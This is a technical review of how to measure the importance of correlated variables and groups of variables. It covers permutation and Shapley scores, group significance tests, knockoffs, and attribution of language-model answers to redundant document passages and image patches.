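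A joint score is harder to interpret when the variables have opposing effects. In the simulations where the outcome was 1 if $x$ exceeded $z$, the joint score approached zero as the correlation approached 1, because the two contributions nearly cancelled in most rows. But $x$ and $z$ were the only variables, and the model predicted the outcome almost perfectly from the small difference between them, so the low joint score does not mean that the pair is useless.

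An example from König and colleagues shows the same effect. A student's exam points are 4 for doing the homework plus 2 for attending a review session. Half of the students do each, but those who do the homework usually skip the session, and only a quarter do both or neither. Attendance alone predicts nothing, because students who attend gain 2 points but are less likely to have done the homework, and the two effects cancel on average. Homework alone accounts for 2.25 of the outcome's variance of 3, and homework and attendance together account for all of it. The permutation scores are 8 for homework, 2 for attendance and 6 for the pair, so the pair appears less important than homework. A teacher who saw only the pair's score would not learn that attending the session helps.

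Residual sugar makes wine denser, but in the wine data, sugar and density have opposite effects on the quality rating. These effects cancel out unless the model has both variables, so both had high refitted scores.

A joint score lower than that of the group's highest-scoring member is a warning sign. In an additive model without interaction terms, it can only mean that the other members, taken together, oppose that variable, and the analyst can plot the curves and report the opposing variables separately. With permutation scores, it could also come from interactions or from a forest's errors. Bosschieter and colleagues also note that a group can outscore the full set of variables if the variables outside the group oppose it. The importance of the full set is therefore not always a safe 100% against which to measure the groups.

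### Depression in adolescents and deaths after hip replacement

Bosschieter and colleagues used their score in two medical studies, which show what grouping can change when several of the conditions hold only partly.

One study covered 1,396 visits by 521 people aged 12 to 18. The model predicted negative valence, a combined measure of fear, anxiety, sadness, loss and threat, which was present at 6% of visits. The model's AUC was 0.874. The 154 variables fell into nine groups, such as sleep, personality traits and the strength of brain networks.

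The most important single variable was emotional stability, one of the personality traits. Five of the nine groups scored higher than that variable, led by life events and childhood trauma, but only five variables from that group ranked in the top 20. Twelve of its variables count life events by whether they were chronic, whether the person could control them, and whether they turned out well, badly or ambiguously. These counts are highly correlated, so each receives only a small part of the credit. An analyst who looked only at single variables would have put personality first and might have missed trauma.

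The groups were not independent, however. When Bosschieter and colleagues retrained the model on only the top three groups, it did almost as well as with all nine. The other six still had sizeable scores because the full model used them, but they added little information to the top three. The scores were also computed on the training rows, so they describe what the model learned and not how well each group predicts new cases.

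The ranking also depended on the method. Neuropsychological tests came third by the additive score, fifth by joint permutation, and seventh in an earlier permutation-based ranking of the same data. All three methods put trauma and personality in the top two. Bosschieter and colleagues prefer their own ranking because many studies link depression to memory and reasoning. This agreement is weak evidence for the score, since a method can match the literature on one group by chance.

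The other study covered 105,336 people who had hip replacements in Pennsylvania between 2012 and 2018. The model predicted death within 90 days, which happened to 0.3% of patients (roughly 300 people), and had an AUC of 0.76. One group of variables described the patient's neighbourhood, including the share of residents living alone, born abroad or without health insurance, median income, education, internet access and walkability. Each of these variables was weak individually, but the group had the highest importance of all, about eight times that of race and more than age and sex combined.

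The size condition matters here because the comparison sets a group of neighbourhood variables against single columns for age, sex, race, other illnesses and where the patient went after leaving hospital. A group of all the patient-level variables might have scored higher. The contributions of correlated variables with similar effects add up, although Bosschieter and colleagues point out that a larger group does not automatically get a higher score, because contributions can cancel. "Neighbourhood" is also a broad name, so a hospital acting on the result would not know whether to help patients who live alone or those without insurance.

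### Which member matters, and what causes the outcome

A joint score applies to the group as a whole, and even a Shapley breakdown by variable does not show whether one variable in the group would be enough on its own.

Two methods describe how a group's members work together instead of dividing a total among them. König and colleagues split a variable's refitted score into what it predicts alone, what its interactions add and what its dependence on other variables adds or removes. By applying the method to pairs, they identified volatile acidity as citric acidity's substitute. *Assessing high-order effects in feature importance via predictability decomposition* (2024) splits a variable's importance into a unique part, a redundant part and a part that appears only in combination, and identifies the other variables involved. This requires searching through sets of variables, though on the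 paper's small data sets a quick greedy search found the same partners as trying every set.

The scores in this section do not identify causes. Au and colleagues state that their scores show which groups matter to a model or a learning algorithm, not to the process that produced the data. In the hip replacement study, the records did not include patients' own incomes, so neighbourhood income partly stands in for them. The high score would look the same whether living in a poor area raised the risk of dying or poor patients had a higher risk wherever they lived. Improving neighbourhoods might help in the first case but do little in the second.

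The second most important variable, where patients went after leaving hospital, has a similar problem. Bosschieter and colleagues suggest that it may reflect how much care was available. But doctors also consider how ill a patient is when choosing between home and a nursing facility, so the variable may predict death because it reflects their judgement of the patient's risk. Scoring it jointly with the patient's illnesses would give a more complete measure of how much the model relies on signs of poor health, but would not show whether sending more patients to nursing facilities would save lives.

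## Statistical tests for groups of variables

An importance score can be above zero by chance, as the single-variable scores on the held-back tumours seem to have been. A statistical test limits how often this misleads the analyst. The null hypothesis here is that a variable adds nothing about the outcome once the others are known. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the null hypothesis is true. Rejecting the null hypothesis only when the p-value is below 0.05 limits the chance of rejecting a true one to 5%. The test's power is its chance of rejecting a null hypothesis that is false.

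Correlation reduces power for the same reason it reduces refitted scores. V1 adds little if V2 can replace it, and a small effect is hard to tell from noise.

### Two variables that fail alone and pass together

Suppose an analyst has 50 rows and only V1 and V2 from the running example. The other causes of the outcome then act as noise with a variance of 1.48. Suppose also that the sample matches the ideal values, so a linear regression gives each variable a weight of 0.368. The usual test divides the weight by its standard error:

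$$t = \frac{0.368}{\sqrt{1.48/(50 \times 0.19)}} = 0.93$$

The 0.19 is the share of V1's variance that V2 leaves unexplained. The p-value is 0.36 for V1, and the same for V2. An F-test instead asks whether both weights are zero. It compares the variance that the pair explains, per variable, with the noise:

$$F = \frac{50 \times 0.516 / 2}{1.48} = 8.7$$

The p-value is now 0.0006. An analyst who tested only single variables would miss a pair that explains a quarter of the outcome's variance. Detecting V1 with 80% probability when V2 is also in the regression takes about 450 rows, while detecting the pair takes about 30.

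Paillard, Collas and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Variable Importance with Statistical Control for Medical Data-Based Prediction*, point out that if a variable's weight stays fixed, its conditional importance is proportional to $1-\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is its correlation with another variable. At a correlation of 0.99, detecting the variable takes about 50 times as many rows as with no correlation.

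### Shuffling the residuals of a whole group

The F-test assumes a linear model. Chamma, Thirion and Engemann (2023), in *Variable Importance in High-Dimensional Settings Requires Grouping*, developed block-based conditional permutation importance (BCPI), a test that works with any model and extends the residual method for single variables to groups. A random forest predicts the group's variables from all the variables outside the group. The analyst shuffles the residuals across test rows, using the same reordering for every variable in the group, and records how much the original model's loss rises in each row, averaged over repeated shuffles.

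If $\bar{d}$ is the average rise over $n$ test rows and $s$ is its standard deviation across rows, the test statistic is

$$z = \frac{\bar{d}}{s/\sqrt{n}}$$

Chamma and colleagues compare $z$ with a standard normal distribution, so a value above 1.64 is significant at the 5% level. (The algorithm printed in the paper leaves out $\sqrt{n}$. Without it, the statistic would be far too small to follow that distribution.)

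Their proof assumes that the gap between the trained model and the best possible one shrinks faster than $n^{-1/4}$ as the data grow. The loss must also change smoothly with the data, and the test rows must be independent of each other and of the training rows. The residual step also assumes, as an earlier section described, that the residuals have the same distribution whatever the values of the other variables.

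### The benchmark

Chamma and colleagues compared methods on simulated data with 1,000 rows and 50 variables in ten blocks of five. The correlation was 0.8 within each block and 0, 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8 between blocks. The outcome was a weighted sum of one variable from each of the first five blocks, plus noise. They ran each setting 100 times.

BCPI with a neural network kept the false positive rate at the 5% target in every setting. With a random forest, the rate exceeded the target when the blocks were strongly correlated, perhaps because the forest predicted less well (an $R^2$ of about 0.8, compared with 0.95). Plain joint shuffling with the neural network also produced too many false positives when the blocks were strongly correlated. All three methods had high power.

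Chamma and colleagues also measured how well each method ranked relevant blocks above irrelevant ones. These three methods, along with GPFI and LOGO, did best. GOPFI and LOGI got worse as the correlation between blocks rose, as expected, because an irrelevant block that is correlated with a relevant one also predicts the outcome. For the same reason, a linear model fitted to each block separately ranked the blocks worst, although it had high power.

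Grouping helps less as the blocks become more correlated with each other. The ideal conditional score of a relevant block is proportional to the variance of its relevant variable that variables outside the block don't explain. When that variable is tested alone, its score is proportional to the variance that all the other variables, including the four in its block, don't explain.

| Correlation between blocks | Variance left when testing the variable alone | Variance left when testing its block |
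|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.54 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Testing variables as a block quadruples the score when the blocks are independent. It doesn't improve the score at a correlation of 0.8, because each variable is then as closely related to the other blocks as to its own.

### Predicting age from brain scans and questionnaires

Chamma and colleagues then predicted the ages of 8,357 volunteers in the UK Biobank, a large British health study. They sorted the variables into 16 groups of very different sizes, including one with 1,485 measures of connectivity between brain regions and one with two education variables. At a significance threshold of 0.001, all but one group of brain measurements were significant. Lifestyle and education were among the most significant groups even with all the brain measurements in the model. Dropping the non-significant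 groups did not visibly worsen the predictions, which were off by 2.9 years on average.

The exception was mean diffusivity, the average of the rates at which water diffuses through brain tissue in three perpendicular directions. The three directional rates formed three other groups. Any of these four groups can be calculated from the other three, so none should be significant in an ideal conditional test, but the three directional groups were. This is probably because the neural network first compressed each group into a few weighted sums, and the test shuffled those sums. The compression halved the computing time in a simulation, but the sums from three groups need not determine those of the fourth.

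### Confidence intervals for any subset

A p-value does not show how important a group is. Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues (2020), in *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance*, provide confidence intervals for the importance of any set of variables. They define importance without reference to a particular trained model:

$$\psi_J = V(f_0) - V(f_{0,-J})$$

$V$ measures how well a function predicts, for example by $R^2$, accuracy or AUC. $f_0$ is the best possible function, and $f_{0,-J}$ is the best one that ignores group $J$. With squared error, this is the ideal LOGO score. *Variable Importance Identification Through Lazy Training for Binary Classification* (2026) uses the same definition.

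To estimate $\psi_J$, the analyst trains one model with the group and one without it, then subtracts the second model's performance on held-out rows from the first's. Because $f_0$ maximizes $V$, a small error in a fitted model lowers $V$ by only roughly the square of that error. If the error shrinks faster than $n^{-1/4}$, its square shrinks faster than $n^{-1/2}$, the rate for ordinary sampling error, and can be ignored in large samples. The 95% interval is then the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

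Williamson and colleagues found in simulations with random forests that the intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time in large samples when they trained and evaluated on different rows, but not when they used the same rows for both.

The confidence interval is not valid when the true importance is zero. The best prediction functions with and without the group are then identical, so the difference between the two models' losses shrinks towards zero in every row, and the estimate no longer follows a normal distribution. Williamson and colleagues therefore evaluate the full model on one half of the data and the reduced model on the other. The difference between these two independent estimates still follows a normal distribution when the true difference is zero.

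The split reduces power because the two halves contain different rows, so their noise no longer cancels. In the example with only V1 and V2, comparing mean squared errors this way would require about 170,000 rows for an 80% chance of detecting V1, compared with 450 for the ordinary regression test. Detecting the pair would require about 580 rows, compared with 30.

With enough rows, even a trivial effect becomes significant. Williamson and colleagues therefore also let the analyst test whether the importance exceeds a chosen threshold $\beta$ rather than zero.

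Williamson and colleagues applied the test to the same 611 HIV viruses that Du and colleagues studied, with 13 groups of variables describing the virus's outer protein. With importance measured by AUC, five groups had p-values below 0.00001. The smallest were for the sites where the virus attaches to human cells (7 × 10⁻⁹) and the sites where the antibody binds (8 × 10⁻⁹). They compared each group with a model that had only the geographic region, so they did not test whether a group adds anything to the other twelve. One of the five groups consists of sites that vary together with the antibody's binding sites, so the groups probably share much of their information.

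### Errors in one model or two

Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *Conditional Feature Importance revisited*, examined why conditional shuffling did well in experiments like those of Chamma and colleagues (Thirion co-wrote both papers). They proved that it has a property called double robustness for single variables. If a variable adds nothing, its conditional score tends to zero as long as either the model that predicts the outcome or the procedure that generates replacement values is accurate. A model that doesn't use the variable makes the same prediction whatever replaces it. If the replacement values are realistic, the altered rows look just like the originals, so the average loss stays the same.

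LOCO lacks this protection because it compares two separately trained models, whose errors may not cancel. In a linear model with jointly normal variables, the error in an irrelevant variable's score shrinks in proportion to $1/n^2$ with conditional shuffling and $1/n$ with LOCO.

However, Reyero Lobo and colleagues found a gap in the earlier theory of the conditional test. If the model ignores a variable, the rise in loss goes to zero in every row, so the normal approximation fails, as it does for refitted scores. They propose either adding a small amount to the standard error, which makes the test more cautious, or using a Wilcoxon test, which ranks the changes in loss across rows by size and checks whether rises outweigh falls. The Wilcoxon test's false positive rate exceeds the target by at most the distance between the true and estimated distributions of the replacement values.

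In a simulation with 100 correlated variables, a quarter of them relevant, conditional shuffling with the enlarged standard error had the highest power of the tests compared. The split-sample test by Williamson and colleagues had low power and was the only one with too many false positives, although its false positive rate had kept to the target in its original simulations, which had only four independent variables.

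Reyero Lobo and colleagues also tested the tumour data from the first section, adding an artificial variable with no effect of its own. The tests with enlarged standard errors found no significant variables. The Wilcoxon test found some while controlling false positives on the artificial variable. Even with this better test, correlation makes the importance of single tumour measurements hard to detect.

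### Testing down a cluster tree

Testing a group requires choosing its size. A small group may have substitutes outside it, while a significant result for a large group is vague. Meinshausen (2008), in *Hierarchical testing of variable importance*, lets the data decide, using a tree of clusters that merges correlated variables first:

1. Test all the variables together.
2. If the result is significant, test each of the clusters into which the tree splits them.
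3. Continue down every branch that is still significant, and stop at any cluster that is not.
4. Report the smallest significant clusters.

Running more tests raises the chance of a false positive, so the procedure controls the familywise error rate, the probability of making even one false discovery in the whole tree. It multiplies each cluster's p-value by the total number of variables and divides the result by the number of variables in the cluster.

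The correction keeps the chance of making any false discovery to at most 5%. The first false discovery on any branch is a cluster with no relevant variables whose parent has at least one, or the cluster of all variables if none are relevant. Such clusters do not overlap, so their sizes add up to at most the total number of variables. The chance of falsely rejecting each one is at most 5% times its share of the variables, so these chances add up to at most 5%.

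If V1 and V2 were among twelve variables and had the p-values from the first example, the pair's corrected p-value would be 0.0006 × 12/2, or about 0.004, and V1's would be 1. The procedure would report the pair and stop there. For single variables, Meinshausen found that the procedure had power comparable to that of a standard multiple-testing correction, and much higher power for larger clusters.

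*Hierarchical Testing in the High-Dimensional Setting with Correlated Variables* (Mandozzi and Bühlmann, 2013) extended the procedure to linear models with more variables than rows. The method selects variables with a lasso on half the rows, runs F-tests on the other half, repeats this for 50 random splits and combines the p-values. The proof assumes that the lasso rarely misses a relevant variable, which is unlikely when variables are highly correlated. Even so, false discoveries stayed within the 5% limit in 39 of 42 simulated settings.

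One setting had 100 rows and ten blocks of 20 variables, with a correlation of 0.9 inside each block and one relevant variable per block. With a strong signal, testing single variables found an average of 1.8 of the ten relevant variables. The hierarchical method found an average of 9.9 clusters that contained a relevant variable, but these clusters typically had more than ten variables. When correlations were modest, testing single variables did slightly better.

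The result also depends on the clustering tree. Mandozzi and Bühlmann clustered the 195 variables of a real data set in two ways and found the same single significant variable with both. One way also produced a significant cluster of 165 variables, which indicates only that at least one other variable matters.

Others have applied the idea beyond linear models. *Understanding Learned Models by Identifying Important Features at the Right Resolution* (Lee, Sood and Craven, 2018) tests a trained model's reliance on groups of variables arranged in a tree, such as the standard hierarchy of medical diagnosis codes. Paillard and colleagues combine a tree of variable clusters with conditional shuffling, and never give a cluster a smaller p-value than its parent's.

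Paillard and colleagues trained a classifier on brain scans of 1,616 people, using the density of grey matter in 116 regions. One task was to separate Alzheimer's disease from milder impairment. The left and right caudate, a matching pair of structures deep in the brain, had a correlation of 0.84. They were significant as a group, though neither was significant alone.

The method found no significant variables in recordings of brain activity from 1,234 people, where all 442 variables had correlations above 0.9. Paillard and colleagues then passed a parent cluster's importance down to its members when the members' own scores had vanished. This selected 55 variables, which gave 96% of the full model's performance and matched a known pattern of brain waves that occurs when people close their eyes. But they have not proved that this version limits false discoveries, and passing importance down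 adds no evidence about which member matters.

### Group knockoffs

Another approach tests all the groups at once by comparing each with artificial copies of its variables, called knockoffs. *The knockoff filter for FDR control in group-sparse and multitask regression* (Dai and Barber, 2016) builds on an earlier method for single variables by Barber and Candès. Each knockoff is constructed without using the outcome and has the same correlations with the other variables as the original does, so an irrelevant variable and its knockoff are equally likely to look important.

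Strong correlation between variables makes their knockoffs poor decoys. If V1 and V2 have a correlation of 0.9, V1's knockoff must also have a correlation of 0.9 with V2, and V2's knockoff with V1. With the standard construction, V1 then has a correlation of 0.8 with its own knockoff, so the two are hard to distinguish in a model. Dai and Barber require knockoffs to preserve only the correlations between groups and those within each group of knockoffs. If the pair V1 and V2 is independent of all other groups, its knockoffs can be completely uncorrelated with the originals.

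The method then fits a lasso that selects whole groups, using both the originals and the knockoffs, and gradually relaxes its penalty. A group wins if it enters the model before its knockoff and loses if its knockoff enters first. Irrelevant groups win and lose equally often, so the number of losses estimates the number of false wins. For example, if 20 groups win and 3 lose at penalties above some threshold, the estimated share of false discoveries is (3 + 1)/20, or 20%. The method chooses the lowest threshold that keeps this estimate below a target.

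The guarantee covers the false discovery rate, the expected share of false discoveries among the selected groups. This standard is looser than the familywise error rate, so it allows more discoveries. The proof assumes a linear model with normal noise and at least as many rows as variables.

Dai and Barber simulated 3,000 rows with 200 groups of five variables, 20 of which had an effect. As the correlation inside the groups rose from 0 to 0.9, single-variable knockoffs rapidly lost power while group knockoffs lost little. Both kept the false discovery rate within the 20% target.

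Group tests suit genetics because people tend to inherit neighbouring variants together. If two variants have a correlation of 0.99, a study may have enough people to show that one of them matters but not which one. A group test can report the stretch of chromosome that contains them, and laboratory work or data from a population with different inheritance patterns can narrow it down. Darst and colleagues' study had 356,341 variables and 680 people, far too few people for Dai and Barber's construction. Studies like it would need a version that models the variables' distribution or selects variables first.

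### Resolution, power and what a significant group means

A group test has the most power when the group contains a variable's close substitutes and little else. Adding V2 to V1 increases power because a test of V1 alone has trouble separating its effect from V2's, but adding irrelevant variables only adds noise. With an F-test, adding eight irrelevant, independent variables to the pair would raise the number of rows needed for the same power by about 70%.

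Large groups are also less useful. In one of their performance measures, Mandozzi and Bühlmann gave no credit for clusters of more than 20 variables, reasoning that a genetic pathway has up to about 20 genes.

A significant group result means only that at least one variable in the group matters, given the variables outside it, so treating every member as a discovery can produce many false ones. Suppose group knockoffs select 20 groups of five variables with a false discovery rate of 20%. About 16 of the groups are real discoveries. If only one variable matters in each of those 16, about 84 of the 100 variables in the selected groups are irrelevant, even though the method controlled the false discovery rate for groups at 20%.

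A group's p-value depends on the number of rows, the noise and how well the model learned, as well as on the group's importance, so a weak group in a large study can have a smaller p-value than a strong group in a small one. Comparing the importance of groups therefore requires their scores, with confidence intervals.

A non-significant group may still predict the outcome well. In the UK Biobank study, mean diffusivity could be closely related to age and still add no information about it beyond the other brain measurements. Dropping several non-significant groups at once is therefore as risky as dropping several low-scoring variables, so Chamma and colleagues checked the retrained model's predictions.

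## Correlated pixels, words and passages

The tests in the last section show which variables matter across many rows. People who use neural networks on images and text often want to know which parts of one input produced one output, for example which passage a chatbot took its answer from. Each pixel, word, sentence or document is then a variable. Shuffling across rows makes little sense here, because the third word of one letter is unrelated to the third word of another. Researchers instead mask a part, by deleting it or replacing it with a blank, and measure how much the output changes. The parts are highly redundant, since neighbouring pixels usually have nearly the same colour and a long report may give the same figure on several pages.

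### A question answered from two documents

Suppose a language model (a neural network that generates text) receives a question and two documents, A and B, that both contain the answer. It answers correctly with probability 0.95 with at least one of them and 0.05 with neither. Leave-one-out removes one document at a time. Removing either document changes nothing because the other is still there, so both score zero, as exact copies do under refitting. Removing both lowers the probability by 0.90. The table compares this with a question that needs one fact from each document.

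| | Either document is enough | Both documents are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Probability with both | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Probability with only one | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Probability with neither | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Leave-one-out score of each | 0 | 0.90 |
| Loss from removing both | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Shapley value of each | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Interaction | −0.90 | +0.90 |

The interaction is the gain from having both documents minus the gains from having each alone. It is negative when the documents repeat each other and positive when they complement each other. The Shapley values are the same in both cases, as they were for the two coins and the two identical columns. Leave-one-out scores differ between the two cases, but they are zero for both a copy and an irrelevant document.

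Some methods repeatedly remove a random half of the documents and fit a linear model to the results. With two copies, each document would again get 0.45. With five copies, a document matters only when the other four are missing, which happens in one case out of 16, so each would get 0.056. The five scores would add up to 0.28, although removing all five documents still causes a drop of 0.90.

No pair of scores, one for each document, can reproduce all the probabilities in either column. If either document is enough, A and B should each score 0.90, but their sum should also be 0.90. Whatever scores we choose, the errors add up to at least 0.90. In *Sum-of-Parts*, You, Qu and colleagues (2023) prove a similar limit for functions that add two products of inputs. In their calculations, the smallest possible total error grew roughly exponentially with the number of inputs, although the number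 of subsets included in the total also doubles with each added input. They call the multiplied inputs "correlated", but the theorem is about interactions. It matters for redundancy because redundancy is an interaction under masking.

They also prove that scoring groups removes the error if there is one group for each term of the function. In the two-document case, scores of 0.90 for A, 0.90 for B and −0.90 for the pair reproduce every probability in the left-hand column.

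### Repeated facts in real documents

Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, measured how often this happens in 420 questions from two benchmarks about long documents with charts and tables. One question asks what share of voters saw more mudslinging than in past elections. The benchmark gives a chart on page 7 as the source, but the answer, 92%, also appears in the text on that page and in a chart and a sentence on page 34.

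In one benchmark, 19.5% of the test questions had a copy of a required fact outside the official source, compared with 28% in the other. Copies were most common in financial reports, where 14 of 26 questions had one. The language model Claude did the annotation, and two human reviewers checked 60 of the questions. Most of the errors they found were copies that Claude had missed, so the true rates are probably higher.

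For questions that a model had answered correctly, the team then masked either the official source alone or every known copy. The last column shows facts that appeared only once, for comparison.

| Model | Questions with a copy | Still correct, source masked | Still correct, all copies masked | Still correct, fact with no copy masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29 | 86% | 31% | 16% |
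| InternVL3-8B | 26 | 77% | 31% | 20% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32 | 94% | 53% | 33% |
| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 25 | 76% | 20% | 11% |

Between 41% and 56% of the correct answers therefore depended on the fact but not on any one place where it appeared. The percentages are rough because the samples are small, but the gap is large for all four models. GPT-6.1 Sol often answered correctly even with every known copy masked, probably because it knew the fact, guessed it from the surrounding text or found a copy the annotators had missed.

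Yuan and colleagues point out that masking every copy of a fact shows that the answer depends on the fact, but not which copy the model read. This distinction matters for systems that refuse to answer when masking the cited passage leaves the answer unchanged. Such systems take the unchanged answer as a sign that the model ignored the evidence, so they would reject well-supported answers whenever the evidence appears twice.

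An automatic search for the copies worked fairly well. For three of the models, masking the copies it found closed 78% of the gap in survival rate between masking one location and masking all of them. A cruder rule, masking every place where the key number or phrase appeared, lowered the survival rate at least as much, but it masked three times the area and so removed more unrelated content.

If a model learned a fact in training, it also has a copy that nobody can mask. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) describes how a passage that supports the answer gets a low score in that case. *Cited but Unused* (2026) tested whether removing passages could show where a claim came from, and found that it did so only weakly. Across six models, leave-one-out had an AUC between 0.54 and 0.67, where 0.5 is chance. Removing all the passages at once did somewhat better,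 at 0.62 to 0.75. ContextCite, which fits a linear model to 64 random removals for each claim, scored 0.507 on the one model reported. Extra removals did not help because the model could still get the answer from other passages or from memory.

### Two ways to credit copies

One response is to accept that redundant inputs score zero. Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026) propose a score called RISE in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*. RISE is the information that a part of the prompt gives about the output beyond what the rest of the prompt gives, divided by the sum of this quantity over all parts. They prove that two exact copies of the same part both score zero.

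This conflicts with Sengupta and colleagues' own illustration, in which two people tell a traveller to turn left, a third gives different directions, and the traveller turns left. They want the first person to get most of the credit and the second almost none, but RISE treats these two alike, so both get zero. They also state that adding a redundant passage leaves the other scores unchanged. This is false if the new passage copies an old one, because the old one's score then drops to zero. The scores are shares, so the lost credit moves to other parts of the prompt.

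The other response is to divide the credit. *MaxShapley* (2025) does this for AI search engines that write an answer from several sources. A language model splits the answer into key points and rates how well each source supports each point. For each key point, the value of a set of sources is the highest rating in the set. If A supports a point with a rating of 1 and B with 0.8, A's Shapley value is (1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.6 and B's is (0.8 + 0)/2 = 0.4. Two exact copies rated 1 would get 0.5 each. Because only the highest rating in a set counts, the exact Shapley values can be computed by sorting the ratings, without running the search engine again. However, the ratings only measure how well a source supports the answer, and the search engine may have taken the answer from somewhere else.

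### The cost of searching for sets

Testing every combination of 20 inputs takes more than a million runs of the model. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) computes Shapley values for retrieved documents and notes that this is feasible only for a small number of them. Testing only small sets doesn't help much, since there are about 75 million ways to choose five sentences from 100.

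Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, handle about 1,000 inputs by assuming that only a few sets matter. They write the model's output as a sum with one weight for each set $T$ of inputs:

$$f(S) = \sum_{T} (-1)^{|S \cap T|}\,F(T)$$

Here $S$ is the set of inputs left unmasked and $F(T)$ is the weight of $T$. In the two-document example, A and B each have a weight of −0.225 in both columns of the table. The pair's weight is −0.225 if either document is enough and +0.225 if both are needed.

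SPEX chooses its masks so that each measurement adds up the weights of many sets of inputs. If few sets matter, most of these sums contain at most one large weight. Changing the masks slightly then flips the sign of that weight in a pattern that depends on which inputs are in the set. SPEX identifies the set from this pattern, the way an error-correcting code recovers a message from a noisy signal.

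On three text data sets, SPEX predicted the model's outputs under random masking up to 20% better than methods that score each input separately. For one question that required facts from several Wikipedia articles, the input had 128 sentences, and the highest-scoring set of three sentences was exactly the three that people had marked as necessary. In a photograph of a dog playing with a basketball, patches showing different parts of the dog had negative interactions, a sign that they were redundant. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) questions the comparison with people's labels, because the labels list items without recording which ones work together.

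SPEX needs about 20,000 runs of the model to explain one output with 100 inputs. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) cuts this to about a tenth by using the fact that when a large set matters, its smaller subsets usually matter too. In samples from two tasks, more than 80% of the subsets made by removing one input from a top set were also among the top sets. Boosted trees learn this kind of structure easily, so ProxySPEX trains them to predict the model's output from the mask and then reads the weights off the trees; about 200 weights were enough.

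The two documents fit this pattern, because A and B have individual weights as well as a joint one. The two coins from the first section do not fit it, so a method that relies on the pattern might miss an interaction like theirs. Both methods also fail when many sets each have a small effect, and even 2,000 runs per answer takes a lot of compute for a large model.

### Patches, sentences and the size of a group

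Scoring larger units takes less computation, as with grouped Shapley values. In images, the usual unit is a square patch, which also groups the most redundant pixels together.

Krell, Mamalakis and colleagues (2025), in *The influence of correlated features on neural network attribution methods in geoscience*, tested patches on simulated maps of sea surface temperature with 460 ocean cells. The outcome was a sum of 460 curves, one for each cell, so each cell's true contribution was known. They made nine versions of the data with increasing correlation between cells, and used four sample sizes, from 1,000 to a million maps. For each combination they trained ten networks that differed only in their random starting weights, 360 in all.

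Krell and colleagues then compared SHAP maps, which show each cell's contribution, with the true contributions. Stronger correlation made the maps' accuracy vary much more but did not lower it on average. With 1,000 training maps, some SHAP maps matched the true contributions closely and others poorly, but with a million, nearly all matched closely whatever the correlation. The results of separate checks on whether the scores fitted each network's behaviour changed little as the correlation rose. The researchers conclude that the networks had learned to use different cells, and that SHAP described each network about as well as it did under weaker correlation.

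They repeated the comparison on four of the ten networks with patches from 2 × 2 to 8 × 8 cells. Agreement with the truth rose most from single cells to 2 × 2 patches, so the networks differed mainly in which of several neighbouring cells they used. Bigger patches show less detail, and 8 × 8 patches divide the map into at most 12 pieces. The networks' maps agreed more with one another when they agreed more with the truth. An analyst who doesn't know the truth can therefore retrain a few networks and use the smallest patch size at which their maps agree.

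Scoring a patch directly and adding up the scores of its cells gave almost identical results. The formula for grouped Shapley values predicts this match because the true function has no interactions between cells, but the two results can differ in other cases. In *Aggregation strategies to improve XAI for geoscience models*, an earlier study of FogNet, a network that forecasts coastal fog, Krell and other co-authors found that results depended heavily on how they grouped the cells. They recommend comparing several groupings, since a single one can mislead.

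Patches work for images because redundant pixels lie next to each other. Redundant passages may be 27 pages apart, so a group of neighbouring sentences can miss the copy. Methods that first score paragraphs and then score the sentences inside the important ones have the same problem. If the first step used leave-one-out, two paragraphs containing the same answer would both score zero, and the method would skip the sentences in both. Text therefore needs groups based on content, like the copies that Yuan and colleagues searched for.

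A network can also learn its own groups. You et al. add a component to a trained network to select up to 20 groups, each covering 20% of the image or text. The original network makes a prediction from each group separately, and another component combines the predictions in a weighted sum. The weights show exactly how the predictions were combined, but not which parts of a group mattered.

Explaining predictions this way reduces accuracy. On images of everyday objects, the original network was wrong 9.7% of the time and the group version 26.7%. The best alternative, which kept only the 20% of patches with the highest SHAP values, was wrong 30.6% of the time. The group version's advantage over this alternative may come partly from using more of the image, since it had up to 20 groups and the alternative had one. Five groups did about as well as 20, but using only two raised the error by six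 percentage points.

### Block scores without rerunning the model

Sengupta, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation-Aware Feature Attribution Based Explainable AI*, avoid masking altogether. Their score, ExCIR, uses only stored inputs and outputs. In each row, it multiplies the input's distance from its typical value by the output's distance from its own typical value. With $N_j$ for the sum of these products over all rows and $D_j$ for the sum of their absolute values, the score is

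$$\text{CIR}_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{N_j}{D_j}\right)$$

An input scores 1 if it always rises and falls with the output, 0.5 if it is unrelated to the output, and 0 if it always moves in the opposite direction. In one comparison, computing these scores took 0.17 seconds, while SHAP took 25.

The group version, BlockCIR, adds up $N_j$ and $D_j$ over the group before dividing. A block's score is therefore a weighted average of its members' scores and cannot exceed the highest of them. Two nearly identical inputs in the paper's tests each scored 0.801, so their block would score 0.801 too. This prevents double counting, as intended, but the score cannot show when a group matters more than any of its members.

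In the running example, V1 and V2 would score 0.85 both individually and as a block, and V3 would score 0.81. This is the order we want, because the score does not depend on whether another variable supplies the same information. But V3 and V4 together would also score 0.81, below V1 alone, although they account for 0.72 of the outcome's variance and V1 accounts for 0.49. An input that strongly lowers the output would rank below an irrelevant one, and a block that combined it with an input that raises the output would score close to 0.5.

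A follow-up, *Explainability of Complex AI Models with Correlation Impact Ratio* (2026), finds that inputs in a correlated block are easier to tell apart if the analyst first transforms them to remove the correlation. The 2025 paper also compared methods by how well a model predicted from only each method's eight top-ranked inputs. Average accuracy was 0.62 for ExCIR and 0.77 for permutation importance. Sengupta and colleagues advise using ExCIR alongside a score that does query the model.
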